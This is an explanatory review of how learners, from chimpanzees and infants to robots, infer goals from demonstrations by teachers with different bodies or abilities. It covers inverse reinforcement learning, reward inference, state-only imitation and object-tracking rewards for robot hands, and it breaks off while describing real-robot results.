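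Twelve chimpanzees aged two to six, from a sanctuary in Uganda, had three tries with each box, half starting with the opaque one and half with the clear one. Sixteen children aged three and four did the same for a sticker. The experimenter told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker and then left the room, because children in a pilot study had thought the game was about copying. Horner and Whiten then counted how many stick insertions went into the useless top hole.

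| Median share of insertions into the top hole | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees who began with the opaque box | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees who began with the clear box | 8% | 0% |
| Children who began with the opaque box | 71% | 80% |
| Children who began with the clear box | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees mostly dropped the useless step once they could see that it was useless, and those that began with the clear box kept skipping it when the box was opaque. Two other tests supported the idea that they understood the mechanism. The same animals usually chose a rake that could touch the food over one that could not (a median of 80% correct, against 50% for guessing), and usually avoided rakes whose food was behind a clear barrier (75%).

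The children copied the useless step whether or not they could see inside the box. Horner and Whiten doubted that the children did so out of ignorance, since children of that age understand such mechanisms in other tests. The researchers suggested that children attend more to actions than to results, and may assume that an adult who does something three times in a row means to do it. In an earlier experiment by Want and Harris, three-year-olds left out a useless action after the adult said "Oops".

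The chimpanzees still copied the demonstrated action to some extent. The front door could be opened by lifting or sliding it. Chimpanzees that had seen it lifted also lifted it in a median of 96% of openings, compared with 33% for those that had seen it slid.

Researchers dispute whether even this was imitation. A chimpanzee that lifts a door may be copying the person's hand or the movement of the door. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2012), in *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions*, argued that puzzle boxes do not separate these two kinds of information. When they demonstrated actions without the information an object's movement provides, all but one of the chimpanzees failed to copy even familiar ones. But the review *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* cites experiments in which apes learned to copy bodily movements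 on request and then copied new ones, though less accurately than children do.

A later review, *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, makes a related criticism of studies of useless steps in general. These studies record whether an animal includes the step, but seldom whether it copies the movement or only its effect on the apparatus. Getting the stick into the top hole can itself be an effect that the animal reproduces. The box experiments therefore give good evidence that chimpanzees leave out steps they can see are pointless, but weaker evidence about how they represent the steps they keep.

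### Infants who switched on a lamp with their heads

In the puzzle-box experiments, the useless step could be separated from the useful ones. When a method is odd but effective, a learner has to decide whether to reproduce the method as well as the result. In 1988 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-old infants an adult who lit a lamp by leaning forward and touching it with her forehead. A week later, two-thirds of the infants used their own heads, although using their hands would have been easier.

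*Beyond rational imitation* (Király, Csibra and Gergely) describes a 2002 variation of this experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király. Some infants saw the adult light the lamp with her head while she held a blanket around her shoulders with both hands. Others saw her do it with her hands free on the table. Later, 9 of the 13 infants who had seen her hands free (69%) used their own heads, compared with 3 of the 14 who had seen her hands occupied (21%).

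The researchers called this rational imitation. If the adult's hands were busy, she used her head only because she couldn't use her hands. The infants could use theirs, so lighting the lamp was the whole outcome. If her hands were free, she must have had some reason to use her head, so the infants copied it. This would be a good way for any learner to allow for a teacher's limitations.

Other groups have repeated the finding several times, but its explanation is in doubt. Király and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original experiment, now say their first account was nearly impossible to disprove, because they had counted both copying and not copying as signs of rationality. Every infant in the study also touched the lamp by hand, usually before trying anything else, so those who copied the head action already knew they didn't need it.

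Király and colleagues' new explanation is that infants treat an odd method as worth learning when an adult seems to be teaching them, for example by making eye contact and talking to them. When the adult's hands are free, they propose, the infant learns two goals, to touch the lamp and to touch it with the head. In a new experiment, infants copied the head action only when the adult communicated with them in this way while demonstrating it. If they are right, the method becomes part of the outcome because of how the adult presents it.

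Two rival accounts don't assume that infants reason about goals. One holds that infants copy an action more readily when the adult's posture resembles one they can adopt. Infants need their hands on the table to lean forward, and an adult wrapped in a blanket doesn't put hers there. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* recounts that Paulus and colleagues tested this account by having the adult rest her hands on two balls on the table. Her hands were occupied, but infants copied the head action about as readily as when her hands were free. *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (Buttelmann and Zmyj, 2012) replied that these results had other possible explanations.

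The other account is that the blanket distracts infants from the action. In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, researchers let infants get used to seeing the blanket before the demonstration. Copying then rose to about 70%, according to a press release from the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft, even though the adult's hands were still occupied. This is hard to reconcile with the original explanation, because a longer look at the blanket should have made the adult's reason for using her head more obvious.

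The dispute matters for robots because anyone who wants a machine to infer which features of a demonstration count will be tempted to use the same rule and ignore what the teacher did only because circumstances forced it. The rule may be good, but the infant experiments are not strong evidence that 14-month-olds use it.

### Robots at four levels of imitation

*The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of how well robots cope as less and less of a demonstration can be copied. A robot watches a video of a person doing a task, then has to do it in its own scene, without a separate description of the goal. Zhou and colleagues change the robot's scene in steps, and each step loosens what counts as a faithful copy. Their example is a person making tea with a tea bag.

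| Level | The robot's scene | What the robot should reproduce | In the tea example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Same objects, same layout | The same motion | Steep the tea bag with the same movement |
| L1 | Same objects, new layout | The same final state of each object | Reach for a tea bag in a different place and steep it |
| L2 | Different objects of the same kind | The same kind of task | Make tea from loose leaves |
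| L3 | Objects of a different kind | The same purpose by other means | Mix matcha powder into water |

The robot isn't given the level, so it must infer from the video and its own cameras how much of the demonstration it can still reproduce.

To train and test robots on this, Zhou and colleagues recorded more than 20,000 pairs of human videos and matching robot performances. About 11,700 pairs come from a real two-armed robot that people operated using virtual reality, and another 10,000 come from simulation. The data cover more than 50 tasks in homes, shops, restaurants, warehouses, hospitals and laboratories. The same human video can serve all four levels, because only the robot's scene changes.

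They then trained nine existing robot-control models, in fifteen variants. Four received a detailed written description of the video, and the other five used the video itself. In simulation, the best variant succeeded in 81% of trials on tasks from its training set, but no variant exceeded 13% on new tasks without further training (the zero-shot setting). The best zero-shot result on real robots was 29%.

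A little practice helped a lot. Zhou and colleagues gave the models ten robot demonstrations of each new task and ran four of them on real robots. People who didn't know the level or the model compared videos of the results with the original demonstration and judged whether the robot had completed the task.

| Real-world success after adaptation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four models | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
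| XSkill, the strongest model | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Average of the other three | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that robots can handle a new layout or a new object of the same kind, and that the real barrier is using a different kind of object for the same purpose (L3). The average scores do drop sharply at L3, but mostly because of one model. XSkill, which learns skills shared by humans and robots, accounts for about two-thirds of the fall between L2 and L3. The other three models decline gradually from L0 onwards, and one of them does equally well at L2 and L3. Each task also had only one substitution per level, so a low score at L3 may partly reflect the designers' choice of substitute.

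The benchmark varies the scene but keeps the gap between the human body and the robot's roughly fixed, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't measure how success would change with a slower gripper or a missing finger. The levels are still a useful scale for such cases. The block robot fails at L0 because it can't reproduce the person's fast movements, but it can succeed at L1 by leaving the blocks in the same final arrangement.

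### Narrow and broad targets

If a designer lists every result that would count as success, adding results to the list can never make success harder, because the learner can still achieve any result it could before. This is the main advantage of a broad target when the learner has a different body or works in a different place.

A narrow target can be impossible to meet. If the robot's cup starts 10 cm from the edge of the table, matching the person's 20 cm push would send it to the floor. In *An Approach for Programming Robots by Demonstration* (Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues, 2005), a simulated arm tried to repeat a person's arrangement of three blocks from four new starting layouts. When the target was relative displacement, other blocks or the edges of the workspace got in the way in three of the four layouts. The software then moved the obstructed block as far as it would go,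 which left the blocks in an arrangement nobody had chosen as an outcome.

An outcome is also defined more narrowly when it includes more of the path an object takes. Requiring the object to follow its whole demonstrated path is stricter than requiring only the same final position, and robotics researchers have used both as rewards.

With a broad target, the learner must choose among the results on the list, and the person may care which one it picks. Someone who wanted tea may be happy with matcha, or may have wanted that particular tea, or something without caffeine. The video of the tea bag fits all three possibilities. This may be why broad targets did not make the robots' task easier in *The Imitator Game*. At L3 the robots could succeed in more ways, but they first had to work out what the person was trying to achieve and which of the objects in front of them would work.

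Mistakes of this kind can also be dangerous. Zhou and colleagues left L3 out for a few tasks in which a substitution would be ill-defined or unsafe, such as handling hazardous liquids in a laboratory. A robot that has to pour one particular chemical needs a target that specifies that chemical, even if the robot must then stop when the bottle is missing. For making a drink or clearing a table, the designer can use a broader target, as long as the learner can infer the person's purpose from what they did.

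## Inferring the intended outcome from a teacher with different abilities

A demonstration shows what the teacher achieved, which may not be what the teacher wanted. Suppose a short person wants to keep bleach on a high shelf, away from a toddler, but puts it on a low shelf because the high one is out of reach. A tall robot that reproduces the result will also put the bleach on the low shelf. To do better, it has to work out where the person would have put the bleach if they could reach higher.

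### From behaviour to a reward

The usual way to infer a teacher's intended outcome is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the teacher's demonstrations. The learner can then look for its own way to earn that reward. This helps because, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes, the teacher's best policy may not be the best one for a different body.

Many methods write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

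R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each feature φ is a number that describes the state, such as a bottle's height above the floor, and each weight w is how much the person cares about that feature. The program starts with initial weights, computes how somebody with those weights would behave, and repeatedly adjusts them until the predicted behavior matches the demonstrations. The learner then trains on the resulting reward.

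Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes inverse reinforcement learning algorithms as different principles for picking one reward from those that fit the behaviour.

In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng found a way to avoid picking the right reward function. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. Let Φ be a policy's expected feature counts, the expected total of each feature over time, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected return is then w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + …. If the learner's feature counts equal the demonstrator's, both earn the same expected return whatever the true weights are.

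Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another essay by Christiano, explains how the method reaches this match. One program finds the weights that best separate the person from every policy the learner has tried so far. The learner then trains a new policy using those weights as the reward. These steps repeat until no weights separate the person from the learner.

Christiano points out that this is still imitation. The learner can never do better than the expert, and it reproduces every quirk that the features can measure. If one feature is the number of bottles on the low shelf, the tall robot has to put as many bottles there as the short person does.

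The method also assumes that the learner can maximise any such reward as well as the person can. Christiano's counterexample is a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot. The first program may come to identify the human by the star, and the learner then spends its training trying to collect stars. It may end up with very few points even if it could have scored as highly as the human. Christiano proposes that the human identify which behaviour distinguishes them from the learner and stop collecting stars, so that the learner can match the demonstration.

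### Noisy rationality and the top shelf

People make mistakes, so most later methods assume that a person usually, but not always, picks the better action. The standard version is called noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the return the person can expect after taking action a in state s. The number β sets how reliably they choose well. They choose at random when β = 0 and almost always take the best action when β is large. A person choosing between two shelves picks the better one 90% of the time when β times the difference in Q is ln 9, or about 2.2.

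Now suppose the robot watches the short person put away five bottles, all on the low shelf. It considers two hypotheses, that the person prefers the low shelf (and so picks it with probability 0.9) or that they are indifferent (0.5). If the robot assumes that the person can reach both shelves, the evidence favours "prefers low" by

(0.9 / 0.5)⁵ ≈ 19 to 1

If the robot knows that the person can't reach the top shelf, both hypotheses predict that the person will always use the low shelf. The likelihood ratio is then 1 to 1, so the robot learns nothing about the person's preference.

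The mistake is worse if the person prefers the top shelf and would use it 90% of the time if they could. A robot that wrongly assumes they can reach it will then favour "prefers low" over the true preference by 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1, and watching for longer will make it more confident in the wrong answer.

The robot avoids much of this problem if it is even slightly unsure whether the person can reach the top. The table shows how strongly the five bottles favour "prefers low" over "indifferent" in that case.

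| Robot's estimate of the chance that the top shelf is out of reach | Evidence for "prefers low" over "indifferent" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 19 to 1 |
| 10% | 4.9 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 100% | 1 to 1 |

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of error in general in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping kept them from noticing a cheaper one. A robot that thinks the shopper compared both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrapping. The same reasoning applies to other kinds of evidence, such as a person's corrections or the state in which they left a room, which can help a robot infer what not to disturb.

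Freedman and colleagues tested how much harm such errors do by simulating people crossing four small grid worlds containing lava. The learner was wrong about which routes the person could have demonstrated. The researchers measured regret, which is how much worse the learner did than if it had used the same inference method with the correct list of routes. The median regret was zero for every type of error, so the learner often chose an equally good route anyway, but the average regret differed a lot between types.

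If the learner thought the person had more options than they did, but the best one really was available to them, the error helped very slightly (an average regret of −0.04). For example, if a person really prefers the low shelf, the robot learns this sooner by assuming they turned down the top one. If the person never had the best option, as with the bleach, the average regret was 0.23. It rose to 2.06, with a worst case of 24.7, when the person also had options that were missing from the learner's list. In the worst of those cases, the person chose the poorest option on the learner's list, and the learner concluded that they wanted the opposite of what they actually wanted.

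Freedman and colleagues suggest that a learner unsure what options a person had should assume there were many, since this makes the most harmful type of error less likely. This is reasonable if the learner knows nothing about the person's limits, but if the robot can see that the person is too short to reach the top shelf, it should use that fact.

### Teachers with mistaken beliefs

A teacher can also fail because they misjudge what their actions will do. Noisy rationality treats such failures as random, but somebody who underestimates gravity makes the same mistake every time. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assumed instead that people act nearly optimally for the world as they believe it to be. In their model, the value of an action is

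Q(s, a) = Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summed over next states s′

Here V(s′) is the value of continuing from state s′, and p̂ is the person's belief about what the action will do, which may differ from the true probability p. The researchers first observe people doing tasks with known rewards and find the beliefs that best explain their actions. They then use those beliefs to infer what the same people want in new tasks. They need several tasks with known rewards, because a person's actions in a single task can be explained by the absurd belief that every action leads straight to the target.

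Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and played as though they underestimated gravity. Their play best fit the beliefs of someone who thought the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then added an assistant that worked out where the player expected each command to lead, then took the action whose actual result would be closest to that.

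With this help, players succeeded in landing significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, they rated whether the game had carried out their intended actions at 5.25 on average, up from 2.75 without help. Nobody could check the inferred beliefs directly, and the assistant had to infer only where a player wanted to be next, not the player's overall goal. Reddy and colleagues tested inferring a whole reward function only on simulated people in a grid world, where their method recovered accurate rewards and standard inverse reinforcement learning failed.

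The same approach would work for the cupboard. The robot could ask the person to fetch something from the top shelf, a task whose goal it knows, and see whether they can.

A teacher may know how the world works and still fail because they don't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person as someone who plans a little, acts, and then plans again. This lets a program infer the person's goal even from a plan that fails.

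### Infants who completed failed acts

Very young children also seem able to infer an intended outcome from failed attempts. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed 18-month-olds an adult trying and failing to do something with a toy. In one case, the adult tried three times to hang a loop on a prong, but it missed and fell each time. The infants then hung the loop themselves, and across the set of toys they completed the intended acts as often as infants who had watched the adult succeed. They were less likely to pull apart a dumbbell-shaped toy after seeing mechanical pincers slip off it than after seeing an adult's hand slip off in much the same way. Meltzoff concluded that infants of this age attribute goals to people but not to machines.

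A later experiment replicated the main result in 18-month-olds but not in 12-month-olds, though the explanation is less certain. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, suspected that infants worked out what to do from the toys themselves. Seeing a loop repeatedly brush against a prong could give an infant the idea of hanging it there, whatever the adult intended.

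The researchers hid the adult's hands behind a screen and showed some infants only how each toy looked at the start and at the end. Other infants saw the relevant parts of the toys touching, but no failed attempt or completed act. Over 20 seconds, both groups completed the act as often as infants who had watched the failures or the full demonstration. The full demonstration led to more completed acts only when the researchers counted each infant's first action alone.

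The second group's results are more informative because those infants produced the end result without ever seeing it. Infants can therefore get from a failed attempt to the intended result, but they may do so by understanding the objects rather than the adult. The pincers experiment is evidence that they understand the adult, but it used only the dumbbell. A robot could also use information from the objects, since a prong the right size for a loop is a clue to the outcome however clumsy the teacher is.

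### Doing better than the demonstrations

People can often recognise a better result than they can produce. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used this in a method called T-REX. It takes a set of poor demonstrations, ranked from worst to best, and trains a neural network to give each state a reward so that higher-ranked demonstrations earn more in total. The network's predicted probability that demonstration j outranks demonstration i is

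exp(r̂ⱼ) / [exp(r̂ᵢ) + exp(r̂ⱼ)]

where r̂ is the demonstration's total predicted reward. This is noisy rationality again, applied to a judge choosing between two demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits, because it would make every pair a tie. The learner then maximises the new reward by reinforcement learning, and may go well past the best demonstration.

Brown and colleagues tried this on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from a partly trained game-playing program and ranking them by their true scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. It scored 221 in Breakout, compared with 32 for the best demonstration, but scored 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. When paid workers compared videos of the demonstrations instead, they judged 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator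 in five of the eight games.

The largest gain, in Q*bert, is weaker evidence that the method inferred the demonstrator's intention. T-REX scored 32,346 against 800 by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a tactic that appeared in none of the demonstrations. Its learned reward for the game also matched the true score poorly.

In a follow-up, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for a person to rank anything. Their method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator's behaviour, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone, and assumes that noisier behaviour is worse. It beat the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated tasks. They also proved that the learner is certain to beat the demonstrator if

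J* − J_D > ε_Φ + 2ε / (1 − γ)

If the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with absolute weights adding up to at most 1, the learner is guaranteed to outperform its teacher when J* − J_D > ε_Φ + 2ε/(1 − γ). Here J* is the best possible expected return, J_D is the teacher's expected return, and γ is the discount factor. ε is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and ε_Φ is the largest gap between the learner's feature counts and those of the best policy. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.01, the last term is 2. For the same errors, a worse teacher makes the condition easier to meet because J* − J_D is larger.

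Adding noise does not help with the bleach, however. The cloned robot always uses the low shelf and a noisier one sometimes uses the top shelf, so D-REX would treat using the top shelf as a mistake. A ranking from the person would show which shelf they prefer, but only if someone had put a bottle on the top shelf for them to judge.

Another approach assumes that the person found their demonstration acceptable, but not that it was close to the best. A beginner may be content with a slow, jerky landing as long as the spacecraft does not crash. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) trains the learner to beat each demonstration by a margin on every measure in a list, such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation. If it succeeds, the person should accept the result however they weigh those measures.

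The main version beat the demonstrators' average in all five simulated tasks with demonstrations from a partly trained program. Human demonstrations were harder to improve on. People playing Lunar Lander averaged 173 points, and only one of the five versions scored higher, with 193. T-REX and the other established methods all scored below zero.

Shah and colleagues also found that maximising a single inferred reward can worsen things the reward leaves out. In a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart, T-REX kept the pole up almost perfectly but moved the cart far more than the demonstrators had. Their method avoids this only for quantities on the list, and somebody has to know that less of each is better. With a bottle's height above the floor, the robot is still trying to find out whether less is better.

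### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

All these methods assume something about how the teacher's goals lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner cannot get that assumption from behaviour. They describe a person as a pair: a reward R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour. The learner sees only the resulting policy, p(R) = π. Any reward at all fits any policy, given a suitable planner. Somebody who always uses the low shelf when both are within reach could be any of these people:

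- someone who wants nothing and uses the low shelf regardless
- someone who wants exactly what they do, and does it perfectly
- someone who wants the opposite and always picks the action they like least.

These people behave identically in every situation, so no amount of observation will separate them.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes each pair, and found that this does not help. All three descriptions above need little more than the policy itself, while a realistic account of a person is probably longer because it has to record all of the person's biases and how strong each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this difference in length but do not prove it. Any realistic account also has a mirror image, with both the goals and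 the planner reversed, that is almost as short. The result as a whole depends on using a reasonable programming language.

The proof assumes that the workings of the environment are known, and these can include how far the person can reach. Physical differences between teacher and learner are the easier part of the problem, because a robot can measure a person's arm but cannot measure, in the same way, how far their choices fall short of their own wishes.

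In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without the formal proof. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The learner has to produce any reasonable approximation of what the person wants, and Christiano considers even this problem wide open. A more accurate model of the person only gives better predictions of their behaviour, and a perfect one leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To improve on the person, the learner needs to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and Christiano thinks describing those may be as hard as describing all human behaviour.

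One reply is that the learner can watch the person act under different conditions. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can identify an expert's reward, and the paper gives algorithms for choosing those environments. For example, someone could put a step in front of the cupboard. If the person then moves the bleach to the top shelf, that single choice favours "prefers high" over "prefers low" by 9 to 1. But the paper's result assumes that the expert is noisily rational, so it does not resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because their third person would move the bottles too.

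Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so people must share assumptions that do not come from observation. Engineers could build some of these assumptions into a learner, and the more successful methods already do. Reddy and colleagues began with tasks whose goals they knew, and a rival method that had to infer goals and beliefs together did much worse. T-REX relies on people ranking demonstrations sincerely.

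Christiano accepts that simple assumptions about human error are good enough in narrow tasks where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts they are good enough for designing a city or running a company. A commenter on his essay suggested that when a person's preference is unclear, an AI system could protect their ability to choose, even if it then serves them somewhat less well. A robot that followed this rule would ask the person before moving the bleach.

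## Robots rewarded for moving objects as a human did

A person who puts a plate in a dish rack usually wanted it there, so a robot watching them has little to infer about their goal. The robot's engineers still have to turn what happened to the plate into a numerical reward that training can increase. They often have only a video of the person, which doesn't record actions a robot could copy, such as the torque at each joint.

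### Learning from states alone

State-only imitation means learning from the sequence of states in a demonstration without using its actions. Unlike action copying, it doesn't require an action to have the same effect for the teacher and the learner, as Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning from Observation*, a survey of these methods.

One family of methods compares pairs of successive states. Let ρ(s, s′) be how often state s′ follows state s when a policy runs, with later steps counting for less. Training then minimises the KL divergence between the learner's pairs (L) and the teacher's (T):

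D(ρ_L(s, s′) ‖ ρ_T(s, s′))

This divergence is an average over the pairs that the learner produces, so reinforcement learning can reduce it by using the following reward, which *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) derives:

r(s, s′) = ln [ρ_T(s, s′) / ρ_L(s, s′)]

Engineers can't count these frequencies directly for a robot with many joints, so they train a classifier to distinguish the teacher's pairs from the learner's. If the classifier gives a probability c that a pair came from the teacher, the reward is ln c − ln(1 − c). An ideal classifier gives c = 0.75 for a pair that the teacher produces three times as often as the learner, so the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the learner produces the pair three times as often, the reward is about −1.1. Once the frequencies match, every reward is zero. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*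 (2018) describes this as a contest in which the learner is rewarded when the classifier mistakes its pairs for the teacher's.

This reward is the same for any two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state. That helps a learner whose body differs from its teacher's, because it may need a different action to produce the same change.

Another approach is to infer the actions missing from the demonstration. An inverse dynamics model takes two successive states and predicts the action that leads from one to the other. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018), the learner first tries out its own body and trains such a model on the experience. It then uses the model to label each step of the demonstration with an action, and learns to copy those actions. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) more directly labels each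 change of state in the demonstration with whichever of the learner's own actions has produced the most similar change so far.

A learner can also predict the next state as it acts, then choose the action that should reach it. This can help even when the teacher and learner have the same body. Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models* describes a test in which agents in a 3D video game learned from recordings of human players. With fifteen recordings, an agent that predicted the next state succeeded 85% of the time, while behaviour cloning levelled off at around 60%.

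The underlying paper, *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?* (Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), explains this as a trade-off. Knowing where the player was heading narrows down which button to press, but predicting it introduces errors, and behavior cloning works better if those errors are too large. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) adds that the action connecting two known states tends to be simpler and less random than a person's choice of what to do next, so a model needs fewer examples to learn it.

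### An early test with mismatched hands

In *State-Only Imitation Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Radosavovic, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether ignoring the teacher's actions helps when the learner's hand differs from the teacher's. They used 25 recordings for each of four tasks: moving a ball, turning a pen, opening a door and hammering a nail. The recordings were of people wearing a virtual-reality headset and a motion-capture glove to control a simulated five-fingered hand.

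The SOIL method trains an inverse dynamics model and a policy together. The model learns from data the policy collects during practice and labels the demonstrations with actions. These labelled demonstrations then guide the policy. The demonstrations have less influence on the policy as training goes on, while a separate reward for completing the task remains.

When the hand was the same as in the recordings, SOIL did about as well as DAPG, a similar method that uses the recorded actions. Radosavovic and colleagues then changed the ball-moving task by making the hand 16 or 32 times as heavy, removing two or three fingers, or replacing the ball with a cube or a banana. SOIL did better than DAPG in every case. A heavier hand needs more force to make the same movement, so the recorded actions were wrong even where the recorded states were still a good guide.

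The experiments took place only in simulation, and the robots learned partly from a task reward. The results are good evidence that states are more useful hints than actions when bodies differ, but they don't show that states are enough on their own.

### When the state includes the teacher's body

A learner may be unable to reach the teacher's states. Suppose a teacher carries a block across four squares, A, B, C and D, moving one square per time step, and a slower learner needs two steps per square, so its sequence is A, A, B, B, C, C, D, D. In four of the learner's seven pairs of consecutive positions, the block stays where it is. This never happens in the teacher's sequence, so the divergence over pairs is infinite.

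Comparing single states instead of pairs removes the problem. The teacher and the learner each spend a quarter of their time in each square, so the divergence is zero. Burnwal and colleagues report that methods for learners with different dynamics compare single states for this reason. But a learner that carried the block backwards from D to A would match the teacher just as well.

Comparing single states doesn't help the block-stacking robot from Christiano's essay if the state includes speed, because the person never stacks slowly.

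Differences in body shape cause similar problems. In *Skeletal Feature Compensation for Imitation Learning with Embodiment Mismatch*, Hudson, Warnell and colleagues (2021) compare this mismatch to a Dachshund imitating a Great Dane. They lengthened the torso of one simulated running animal and the legs of another, then trained each altered animal to imitate the original running at full speed. State-only imitation did worse on the altered bodies.

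Hudson and colleagues addressed this by scaling and shifting each of the learner's body measurements, such as a joint angle or the height of the head, before the classifier received them. The amounts are learned during training. They kept this correction simple because a more powerful one might make a stumbling learner's measurements look like an expert's. With the correction, three simulated humanoids learned to walk from recordings of a person, which they did not do reliably without it. The researchers still had to decide which of the person's measurements corresponded to which of the robot's.

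A more drastic solution is to leave most of the body out of the comparison. Hudson and colleagues describe earlier work by Merel and others in which the classifier received only the position of an arm's tip, and a three-link arm learned to imitate a two-link arm.

If the task is to move an object, engineers can ignore the body and compare only the object's positions and orientations. A plate can follow the same path whether a human hand or a robot gripper moves it. An object-tracking reward is higher when the object stays closer to the path it took in the demonstration. Engineers can compute the reward from the distance between the two paths, so they don't need a classifier. This reward is a modern version of the effect metrics that Alissandrakis and colleagues chose by hand, with the object's whole path as the effect to match.

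### One video of a human hand

The most thorough test of this idea on a real robot is Human2Sim2Robot, a Stanford system described in *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap* (Lum, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The robot has a seven-joint arm and a 16-joint Allegro hand, which is much larger than a human hand. It learns each task from a single video that includes depth data.

The researchers first scan the object and the workspace with a phone app and build a copy of both in a simulator. They then extract from the video the object's path (its position and orientation in every frame) and the pose of the person's hand shortly before the object starts to move. Software finds a robot pose that puts the knuckle and fingertips roughly where the person's were, and each practice attempt begins with the robot's hand near that pose.

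The robot practises in simulation, and its reward at each step is

r = exp(−αd)

To compute d, the researchers attach three imaginary points, called anchor points, to the object, each 20 cm from its origin along a different axis. They add up the three points' distances from where they should be at that moment. A shift moves all three points and a rotation moves at least two, so d reflects errors in both position and orientation. With the paper's value of α = 10 and d in metres, the rewards are as follows.

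| Object compared with its target | d | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 0 | 1 |
| 2 cm away, correctly oriented | 0.06 m | 0.55 |
| In the right place, turned 10° about one axis | 0.07 m | 0.50 |
| 5 cm away, correctly oriented | 0.15 m | 0.22 |

A 10° turn therefore lowers the reward slightly more than a 2 cm shift. Moving the anchor points closer to the object's origin would make orientation matter less. For an object such as a bottle, which looks the same at any rotation about its long axis, the researchers can keep only the anchor point on that axis, so that spinning the bottle doesn't lower the reward. Lum and colleagues otherwise used the same settings for every task.

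The reward also depends on speed, because the target moves along the path at the person's pace. A practice attempt ends if d exceeds 0.25 m, which happens when a correctly oriented object is more than about 8 cm from its target. If a person moves a box at 20 cm per second and a robot can move it only half as fast, the robot's box is 10 cm behind its target after one second, and the attempt has already ended. An engineer would have to slow down the demonstration before using this reward for the slow block-stacking robot.

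Training one policy takes between 5 and 24 hours on a single graphics processor, which simulates 4,096 robots at once and produces roughly a year of experience. The simulator varies the object's weight, size and friction, and occasionally pushes it at random, so the policy learns to handle unexpected conditions. The researchers then run the policy on the real robot without further training, while a camera tracks the object.

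### Results on the real robot

Lum and colleagues tested the robot on seven tasks, with ten trials each. It had to push a snack box or a plate up to a fixed box, tip the snack box onto its side, lift a pitcher and hold its spout over a saucepan, or perform sequences of such steps. The hardest sequence was to tip a flat plate up against the fixed box, lift it and put it in a dish rack. The robot could earn partial credit on sequences.

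The researchers compared the method with three ways of copying the person's hand movements, all based on the same video. Replay converted the movements into robot movements and repeated them exactly. Object-aware replay shifted the movements to match the object's new starting position before repeating them. Behaviour cloning trained a policy on 30 artificial demonstrations, made by applying object-aware replay to different starting positions.

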